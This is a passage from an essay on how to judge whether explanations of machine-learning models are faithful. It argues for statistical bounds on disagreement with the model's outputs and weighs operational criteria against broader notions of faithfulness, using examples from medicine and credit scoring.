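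It doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Suppose a medical model has a special rule for a rare disease, and a hospital has records of four patients with it. An explanation of the rule matches the model's yes/no output for all four. At 95% confidence, the exact upper limit on the disagreement rate is 53%, which is vacuous because a coin toss would disagree only 50% of the time on a balanced task. A fifth matching patient would lower the limit to 45%, making the bound non-vacuous, but the explanation may have been perfectly faithful all along. The hospital could invent more patient records and label them with the model, but these may not resemble real ones.

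A third reason applies to bounds on the model's own risk. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because we should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The SAE certificate goes against this advice by scoring the model on the actual next token, which is why even a perfect reconstruction would have failed on random tokens. A bound on disagreement with the model's outputs avoids this problem.

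Some explanations also make no predictions to score. A heat map, for example, only marks the words that mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a proposal to show people an input and its explanation and ask them to predict what the model will do. One could bound their error rate, but the bound would depend on the people as well as the explanation.

It is easier to defend a narrower condition, that an explanation which claims to predict a model's outputs on a stated distribution must have a low true disagreement rate. We can reject such an explanation by using a lower bound on the rate, instead of an upper one, to show that the rate is too high. If the explanation disagrees with the model on 3,000 of 10,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate at 28.8% or more, with 95% confidence. That is enough to reject the explanation if we allow disagreement on at most 5% of inputs. If the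 confidence interval includes 5%, the question is still open and we need more data.

### Why a working criterion is still useful

Operational criteria are still useful because, without them, it is easy to defend an explanation by changing what "faithful" means whenever a test goes badly. Cronbach and Meehl complain that psychologists had presented elaborate rationalisations as validation. They insist on explicit, public steps from a construct to observations, and say that nobody can keep claiming to measure a construct after repeated negative results.

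They also quote a stricter view from the psychologist Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. They answer that a pattern of results can support an inference to something we don't observe directly. People who believe that faithfulness is more than agreement can give the same answer, but only if they can say what results they expect. Researchers do this kind of work when they test causal metrics on systems with known explanations.

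To compute a bound, people also have to be specific: they must name the distribution, the loss and the confidence level, and say whether they chose the explanation before or after seeing the data. For example, "This decision tree is faithful to our credit model" is much harder to check than "This decision tree agrees with the model on at least 95% of last year's applications, with 95% confidence." Readers can also see that the second claim may not hold for next year's applicants.

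According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Uljana Feest defends operational definitions in psychology by arguing that researchers who offered them were partially and temporarily specifying how they used a concept, not giving its full meaning. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal could say the same about their use of "faithful", which they restrict to average risk on one distribution. Their criterion would then be provisional, and they could revise the threshold when it accepts a reconstruction that changes most of the model's predictions.

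A criterion can also serve as a standard for a declared use. Nagarajan distinguishes three uses of a bound on a network's error, which are to explain why the network does well on new data, to predict how well it will do, and to suggest better ways of training. A held-out bound is useless for explaining the network's performance but reasonable for predicting it. Similarly, a regulator could require a bank to certify 95% agreement between its credit model and a readable tree before replacing the model with the tree. An explanation that fails may still be faithful, just as an untested drug may work, but the regulator can reasonably leave it to the bank to collect more data. An auditor looking for discrimination needs a different standard, one that includes applicants whose ethnicity differs from what their district would suggest.
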